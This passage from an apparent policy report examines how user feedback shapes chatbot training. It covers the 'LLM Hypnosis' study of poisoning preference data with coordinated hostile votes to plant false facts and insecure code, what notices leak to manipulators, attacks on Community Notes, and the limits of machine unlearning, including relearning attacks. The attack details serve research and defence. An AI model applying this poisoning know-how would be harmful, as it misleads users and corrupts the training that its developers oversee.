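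In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this on open models with seven billion weights, using simulated feedback. In most tests, the training data contained 2,000 examples of feedback, a tenth of them from the attacker. The attacker could write prompts and rate the answers, but could not edit the answers or access the training software.

Once the model had been trained, the researchers gave it a true and a false statement and asked which was right. For an invented animal, it chose the false statement up to 65 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent before training. For false financial news, the share rose from 34 to about 81 per cent. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked only overall quality would miss the damage.

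The number of hostile votes mattered more than their share. A hundred were enough for a statistically significant effect on the financial news, and when hostile votes were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false statement 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ordinary votes don't cancel hostile ones because they concern other subjects. This fits the earlier example of votes on a rare topic, where each vote has much more influence.

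The model was much harder to mislead when it had to answer in its own words. It did not repeat the false facts after up to 5,000 votes, as many as 40 per cent of them hostile. In a preliminary test with 5,000 hostile votes among 10,000, it gave false answers 16 per cent of the time. The attack worked better when the attacker only had to make the model prefer something it could already do. In programming tasks, 60 per cent of the solutions contained a security flaw that the attacker had voted for.

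The effect also depended on the training method. With direct preference optimisation, the model chose the false statement about the invented animal in only 11 per cent of cases, and produced false answers of its own in 5 per cent. Commercial models are much larger, and their makers may have filters that the researchers could not test, so the same votes might not work on ChatGPT or Claude. Hillel and colleagues say they contacted major providers to help them prevent such attacks.

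The risk is greater where few people give feedback. Han and colleagues at Meta call user feedback "occasionally adversarial". Users there give a heart to only about one answer in 1,000, so a hundred coordinated hearts would match all the genuine ones on about 100,000 answers. Meta's separate safety score penalises harmful text, but it would probably not catch a polite, plausible falsehood about a share price.

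### What a notice adds for a manipulator

Even without a notice, a manipulator can often question the new version of the chatbot to find out whether an attempt worked. If the share of answers recommending a certain drug has risen from 5 to 8 per cent, asking each version about 1,000 questions would usually reveal the increase, and a simple program could send them. If the manipulator planted an invented fact that appears nowhere else, one answer repeating it is enough.

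A notice can tell users what happened inside the company, which they can't learn by asking the system questions. Suppose the marketing agency tries ten styles of comment from ten accounts, and three of the accounts receive the notice "We added your correction to our training data." The agency now knows which styles passed the filters, perhaps weeks before the new version comes out, and can use them from its other 190 accounts.

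| Notice | What a manipulator learns that questions to the chatbot would not reveal |
|---|---|
| Receipt notice | Almost nothing |
| Use notice | Which votes and comments passed the filters |
| Group notice | How many reports the company used, if it gives a number |
| Individual notice | How far one account's votes moved the model |

A use notice is therefore riskier than a group notice, although the company needs less evidence to send it. An individual notice would be the most useful to a manipulator, who could compare methods by their measured effects, but the company would rarely have those measurements.

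Explaining why a correction was rejected helps manipulators too. If the company tells the agency that it discarded a comment because it resembled 40 others, the agency learns to vary its wording. The company could send the same short message to everyone whose correction it discards, but then a pharmacist with a genuine warning would not know what to fix or contest.

### Delay, grouping and limits on accounts

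Sending use notices twice a year instead of every week gives a manipulator two chances a year to learn from mistakes, rather than 52. The delay also gives staff time to find coordinated accounts before confirming anything to them. But it doesn't hide a change that anyone can see in the chatbot's answers, and honest users have to wait too.

Timing also matters if the company gives more weight to feedback from people with a good record. On X's Community Notes, volunteers write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's, and X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. According to Community Notes' *Contributor scores*, a rating normally counts towards a rater's record only if it came before the note's first verdict. Otherwise people could build a good record by agreeing with known results. A company that scored its users this way would need to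 stop counting ratings on a topic before it told anyone the outcome.

Grouping reports in one notice makes it harder for the agency to tell whether its own votes worked. If it supplied 100 of 3,000 reports about medicines, it can learn little about those 100 from a notice about all 3,000. Grouping fails on rare topics, where the agency's accounts may be most of the group. A minimum group size doesn't help there, because 200 accounts run by the agency look like 200 people.

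A company can limit how many votes it uses from each account. If it uses at most five per account on any one topic, someone who wants 100 coordinated votes counted needs 20 accounts. The limit makes manipulation more expensive if accounts are hard to get, for instance because each needs a verified phone number. Differential privacy would limit each account's effect more strictly, but the limit for 20 accounts would still be 20 times the limit for one.

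Weighting people's feedback by their record is harder to evade, though it can fail suddenly. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 people. Its filter, which removes raters who often disagree with the final verdicts, worked well while hostile raters were few. When about 12 per cent of raters consistently marked down helpful notes, they shifted the verdicts so far that they no longer stood out as dissenters. The system then published only unhelpful notes.

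The hostile raters in that test acted independently. The researchers also found that coordinated raters making up between 5 and 20 per cent of the total could suppress helpful notes of a particular political leaning. These results come from simulations, and even without hostile raters the algorithm left more than 40 per cent of helpful notes unpublished.

A filter of this kind could also exclude the pharmacist. If most users thank the chatbot for its wrong answer about simvastatin, her correction will disagree with the majority. To avoid penalising her for being right, the company would need to judge raters on questions whose answers specialists have checked.

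Before it sends any notices, the company could show an independent auditor the votes behind a change, with the time of each vote and a code for the account that cast it. The auditor might see that 200 accounts opened in the same week and rated only answers about one drug, which nobody could discover by questioning the chatbot. The company could then hold back notices to those accounts and remove their votes from the next round of training. This takes time and money, so it suits changes in medical or financial answers better than changes in tone.

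### What secrecy hides from everyone else

Keeping the effects of feedback secret also protects a manipulator who has already succeeded. Suppose the agency's votes have made the June version recommend its client's drug more often. A pharmacist who notices may assume that new research prompted the change. If she learns from a group notice that the change followed reports from 200 users, she has a reason to question it, and so do journalists and the drug's competitors.

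Reddit, a discussion site where users vote on posts, once blurred its visible vote totals so that people running voting programs couldn't tell whether the programs' votes still counted. The blurring also misled honest users. According to The Daily Dot, it added false downvotes that made very popular posts drift towards a display of "55 percent like it". A Reddit employee said this gave "the false impression of Reddit being an extremely negative site", and the company removed the totals.

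X publishes the algorithm and data behind Community Notes so that anyone can audit them, which allowed Truong and colleagues to find the point at which the filter fails. Meta and TikTok have adopted the same core algorithm but give researchers neither their data nor their code. A public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions, makes the same complaint, noting that X's programme could be analysed but that there was no way to verify how many people contribute to Meta's or TikTok's.

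Openness has not stopped people from trying to manipulate Community Notes. The Columbia Journalism Review found that users on Telegram, a messaging app, were trying to get published notes hidden again. They can tell whether they have succeeded because the note disappears. Manipulators can also learn from Truong and colleagues' paper how many accounts they need. But the same weakness may exist in Meta's and TikTok's versions, where outsiders can't measure it or press the companies to fix it.

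The case for secrecy is strongest for the filters and for which accounts got past them, because manipulators can't easily learn either another way. It is much weaker for the change in the chatbot's behaviour, which manipulators can measure themselves. If the company keeps that change secret too, honest users are the most likely to miss it, because they have no reason to test the chatbot repeatedly.

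## Taking a correction back: the limits of machine unlearning

Suppose the pharmacist sent a second correction in March, saying that azithromycin, a related antibiotic, is as dangerous with simvastatin as clarithromycin is. In June she learns from a use notice that the company trained on it. She looks up the drugs and finds that she was wrong, because azithromycin hardly affects how the body breaks down simvastatin. She now wants the company to undo her correction.

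Without the notice, she would probably never have looked at the message again. Other users may react to a notice by withdrawing their consent, perhaps because they remember describing a patient or don't want to help train a commercial product. A company that tells people what their corrections did should expect some of them to ask for a reversal.

The company can delete the stored message, leave it out of future training, and try to remove its effect from the models it has already trained. The first two are database work. The third, machine unlearning, is much harder, because training spreads the effect of each example across the model's weights, and nobody can pick out the part that came from the pharmacist's message.

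### What the law requires

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people have their personal data erased, but only on certain grounds. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, lists six in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). Four could apply to a correction: the company no longer needs the data, the user withdraws her consent and the company has no other legal basis, she successfully objects to the use, or the company used the data unlawfully. The right also has five exceptions, such as when the company needs the data for a legal claim.

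The six grounds do not include a mistake by the user. The pharmacist would have to withdraw her consent or object, even though her actual reason is that her message was wrong.

Deleting the stored message is harder than it sounds. For the EDPB's report, 32 authorities questioned organisations about erasure and received 764 replies. Half of the authorities that reported back had concerns about back-ups. Many organisations had no procedure for erasing one person's data from a back-up and waited for the back-up to expire. Others chose to anonymise the data instead of deleting them, but sometimes masked only part of them, which does not satisfy the law. A chatbot company would make the same mistake if it only unlinked the pharmacist's account from a message that still described her hospital and patient.

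Once the company has erased every copy, it can't train on the message again. If it can't edit a back-up, the EDPB expects it to keep track of erasure requests and apply them when it restores the back-up, so it would keep the correction's identifier after deleting the correction. If it passed the message to other organisations, it may also have to take reasonable steps to tell them about the request, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. But Article 17 probably doesn't cover practice questions that a model wrote from her message, if they contain nothing about her or her patient, so the company could delete the message and keep training on those questions.

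The main guidance on already trained models is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concludes that a model can contain personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to get someone's data out of it, whether by deliberate extraction or by asking ordinary questions. Regulators must judge this case by case. If a company trained on data unlawfully, regulators can order it to erase part of the dataset or, where that is impossible and the order would be proportionate, the whole dataset or the model itself. They may also consider whether retraining is feasible and would solve the problem.

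The pharmacist would have trouble using this to undo her correction. A tendency to warn about azithromycin is not information about her, so Article 17 probably gives her no right to have it removed. Withdrawing her consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful either. Her patient has a stronger case, because he never agreed to anything and the model might repeat details about him. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that computer scientists often read Article 17 as covering trained models as well as training data, but that how it applies to models is still debated.

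Consent may soon matter less. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that on 21 October 2026 member states agreed on a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the position would expressly allow companies to develop and run AI with personal data on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. Many companies already rely on this basis, though its use for training has been legally disputed. A user who never gave consent can't withdraw it, so she would have to object, and the company could argue that its reasons outweigh hers.

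White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. Regulators would therefore still have to decide which models contain such data. None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament will probably settle its own position in February 2027.

### Retraining in parts

Exact unlearning gives the company a model it would have been just as likely to train had it never received the correction. The simplest method is to delete the correction and retrain from scratch, but doing this for every request costs far too much.

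Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a cheaper method called SISA, short for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated":

1. The company divides the training data into parts called shards, for example 20 equal ones, and puts each example in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. It adds the shard's data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice.
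3. To answer a question, the 20 models vote.
4. To delete an example, the company takes it out of its shard, returns that shard's model to the last checkpoint that had not seen it, and continues training from there.

One deletion affects one shard, so the company retrains on at most a twentieth of the data. The saving shrinks as the company handles more requests together. Eight randomly spread requests will affect about seven of the 20 shards on average, and 60 will affect about 19. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard.

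They tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each.

| Task | Deletion requests | Speed compared with full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times as fast | Under 2 percentage points |
| Photographs of house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times as fast | Under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet, a large collection of photographs | 39 | 1.36 times as fast | 19.45 percentage points |

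Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which is enough to read house numbers but not to tell apart the many kinds of object in ImageNet. The loss of accuracy on complex tasks shrank to about two points when the models started from one already trained on other data.

Companies seldom build large language models this way. Twenty models would need about twenty times the computing power to answer each question, and combining their outputs by vote is harder for a paragraph than for a label such as "cat". A company also can't convert a model it trained in the ordinary way. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Meta's very large Llama 3 405B, and add that even methods that only approximate this kind of removal are very expensive at that scale.

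Sharding would also weaken corrections. The pharmacist's message would reach only one of the 20 models, and the other 19 could outvote it. Her mistake about azithromycin would then have little effect, but so would her sound warning about clarithromycin.

A chatbot company can still start from a saved checkpoint and repeat only the last stage of training, as it would to measure the effect of a group of reports. In the pharmacist's case, it would retrain the reward model without her message, then retrain the chatbot using the new reward model's scores. Doing this for every request would be wasteful, but the company could collect withdrawals for six months and leave all those corrections out of the next scheduled version. Exact removal is therefore realistic for future versions, though people would keep using the June version until the next one is released.

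### Editing the finished model

Approximate unlearning changes the weights of the finished model instead of retraining it. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), most methods train the model further on the very data it should forget. One of them, gradient ascent, reverses the usual direction of training:

ordinary training: new weights = old weights − η∇ℓ

gradient ascent: new weights = old weights + η∇ℓ

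Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on the pharmacist's correction, and η (eta) is a small number that sets the size of the step. Unlike ordinary training, gradient ascent makes the model fit her correction worse. The company needs her message to calculate the gradient, so it has to do this before it deletes the stored copy.

Another method records how each batch of data changed the weights and later subtracts that change. But her correction also slightly altered how the model responded to every later training example, and subtracting the recorded change leaves those differences in place.

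Researchers usually test unlearning by asking the model about what it should have forgotten, often with multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Many methods do well until someone trains the model further. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites experiments from 2024 in which leading methods had recovery rates above 88 per cent after an attacker retrained the model. It adds that even harmless training on an unrelated task can bring the knowledge back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that with one well-known method, training on ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities. It also covers a paper which concludes that current methods mainly hide knowledge instead of removing it.

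*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested a new unlearning method, K-FADE, and earlier ones. The researchers then trained the altered models for 200 more steps of eight examples each, and none of the methods withstood this. K-FADE held up best when the new material was Wikipedia text, but failed when the material was closer to the subject the model was meant to forget.

One result was encouraging for companies that keep their weights private. The researchers saved the change that K-FADE had made to the weights and added it again after the extra training. This lowered the model's score on the biology questions even when the extra training had used the forbidden material itself. A chatbot company could reapply its removals this way after each update, but it couldn't do so for a model that people had already downloaded.

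Compression can undo a removal too. Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits to make the model cheaper to run. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.42 to 0.38 and the compressed version keeps one decimal place, both values round to 0.4 and the change disappears. A company should therefore test the compressed version that users will get.

These experiments concerned whole subjects, such as dangerous biology, which a model learns from many documents. A single correction has a much smaller effect. That effect may be easier to undo, but the company would need about as many training runs to confirm that it was gone as to detect it.

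Removal is still necessary with differential privacy. As Bourtoule and colleagues point out, differential privacy keeps each example's effect small but doesn't eliminate it.

### Why the weights can't prove deletion

If the pharmacist doubts the company's claim that it has removed her correction, an expert could not settle the question by inspecting the model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that a company can reach the same weights with or without a given example.

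Their argument relies on the way training software processes examples in small batches and moves the weights according to each batch's average gradient. Suppose a model has one weight, and a batch contains the pharmacist's correction, with a gradient of 0.2, and two other examples, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.1. The average is 0.2. A batch without her correction, with gradients of 0.3, 0.4 and −0.1, has the same average, so it moves the weight by the same amount.

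A real model has far more weights, so an exact match is unlikely. But the researchers found close enough matches for standard models and datasets by drawing many random batches and keeping the best. An auditor who repeats the training has to tolerate small differences anyway, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different computers.

A dishonest company could use such batches to write a false training log. Without changing the model, it could replace every batch in the log that contained her correction with one that did not, and show the auditor a consistent training history. Even an honest company might face this ambiguity. If another pharmacist had sent the same message, the company could have reached the same weights by using his twice and leaving hers out.

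Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can check only the procedure the company followed, not the resulting weights. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, designed a cryptographic way to do this. After a deletion, the company gives the user a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed unlearning procedure correctly and that her data are not in the new training set. They showed that it works for simple statistical models and neural networks, which are far less complex than a commercial chatbot.

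Even a perfect proof of this kind would cover only the data and procedure named in it. The company could have kept a copy of the pharmacist's message elsewhere or be training on a paraphrase of it. For now, her best protection would be an independent auditor with access to the provenance records, the training software and the staff who run it.

### Removing data and preventing answers

Even if the company retrains the model without the correction and proves that it did, the chatbot may still warn people about azithromycin, because other users may have made the same mistake or the model may have applied the sound warning about clarithromycin too broadly.

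Bogen and colleagues make this point with CommonCanvas, an image generator. Its developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse, so the training data included no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the licensed pictures included people's own photographs of him, such as those from Disney parks. Similarly, a model might produce someone's phone number even after its developers had removed every example containing it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.

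A company can also block an answer without removing the data behind it. It could filter a patient's name out of the chatbot's answers, but the name might still be in the weights, and the filter would have to store some form of the name to recognise it. Bogen and colleagues warn that removing some facts may change answers on subjects that seem unrelated, and that a filter may block harmless text.

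The right remedy depends on why the user wants to withdraw her correction. The pharmacist mainly wants patients to get correct advice about azithromycin, so the company would help them more by adding a checked example to the next round of training and testing the result than by erasing her message. If she is worried about her patient's privacy, the company should delete the message and test whether the chatbot repeats any of the patient's details. If she objects to working for the company without pay, only leaving her message out of training respects her wishes, even if the chatbot's answers stay the same.

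Removing a user's data to protect her privacy can also draw attention to that data and reveal what it was. If the company deletes one vote from the simple one-number reward model and the prediction falls from 63.6 to 60 per cent, anyone who can query both versions can work out that the missing vote was in favour. With a chatbot, someone who had kept the old version could ask both versions the same questions and look for details that only the old one gave.

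The risk is greatest when a company removes one correction, changes nothing else and announces the removal. Combining many removals with an ordinary update makes each one harder to find. The company should also avoid saying publicly what a removed correction was about.

### When each version learns from the last

All of these methods assume that the other training data would have been the same without the correction. That assumption fails when users react to a model that the correction has already changed.

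Cursor's training loop is an example of this. It produces a new checkpoint every five hours, each trained on users' reactions to the one before. Suppose a programmer complains on Monday that the model deleted a file, and the next checkpoint becomes slightly more likely to ask before deleting anything. Other programmers answer these questions or complain about them, and their reactions help train the checkpoint after that. If the first programmer withdraws her complaint a week later, the loop will have produced about 33 checkpoints since she made it.

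If the company deleted the complaint but kept all 33 checkpoints, the complaint's effects would remain. The company could instead go back to Monday's checkpoint and repeat the 33 rounds of training with everyone's data except hers. This would remove the complaint's direct effect but not its indirect effect, because the data would still include reactions to questions that the model might never have generated without her complaint.

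To remove both, the company would have to go back to Monday's checkpoint and throw away all the feedback collected since the complaint first changed the model. A company with thousands of users could not do that for each withdrawal without repeatedly losing everyone's feedback. It also cannot reconstruct the missing data, because nobody knows how the other programmers would have reacted to a slightly different model.

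An indirect effect can fade or grow. If each round preserved 90 per cent of the difference a complaint made, about 3 per cent would be left after 33 rounds. If users' reactions instead increased the difference by 5 per cent each round, it would be five times as large after the same number of rounds. Even the larger effect would probably be too small to detect for one complaint, but it might be detectable for thousands of similar complaints.

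The same thing happens more slowly when a company updates its model twice a year. Suppose the June version warns needlessly about azithromycin, and some patients thank it for the warning. If the company counts thanks as approval, the December version may learn the same mistake from the patients' messages, even if the company leaves the pharmacist's message out of the training data. Her withdrawal doesn't oblige the company to delete the patients' messages, because they aren't her data.

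### What the company can truthfully say about a withdrawal

The company can make several definite statements if it has done the work behind them.

| What the pharmacist would read | What the company must have done |
|---|---|
| "We have deleted your message. The last back-up containing it will expire on 30 September." | Found every copy, and checked when it overwrites its back-ups |
| "We will not use your message in any training that starts after today." | Removed it from every dataset, and kept its identifier in case staff restore a back-up |
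| "We used your message to train the June version, and we have not changed that version." | Checked the provenance record |
| "We trained the December version without your message, starting from a checkpoint older than the message." | Retrained both the reward model and the chatbot from that checkpoint |
| "We adjusted the chatbot, and it did not reveal your patient's details in any of 300 tests." | Applied approximate unlearning or a filter, then tested the version that users get |

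The company should not write "the chatbot has forgotten your correction" or "your correction no longer has any effect". After approximate unlearning, it can't know that either statement is true. Even after exact retraining, other people's reactions to the June version may still pass on part of the correction's effect. If the company keeps practice questions that a model wrote from her message, it should either add to the second statement in the table that it will go on using them, or delete them as well.

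Because removing data after training is so difficult, the best time to let users withdraw a correction is before training. The EDPB's opinion suggests, as an optional safeguard, that companies wait a reasonable time between collecting data and training on them, so that people can exercise their rights. It also suggests letting people erase data even when none of the grounds in Article 17 applies, which would cover an honest mistake.

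The company could have written to the pharmacist in March, "We plan to train on your correction from 1 May. You can change or withdraw it until then." She might have noticed her mistake about azithromycin while the company could still fix it by deleting one row from a dataset. A company that trains every five hours can't give weeks of notice without training on data that is weeks old, which would defeat the purpose of training so often. It should tell users before they send feedback that it can stop using the feedback later but can't fully undo its effects.
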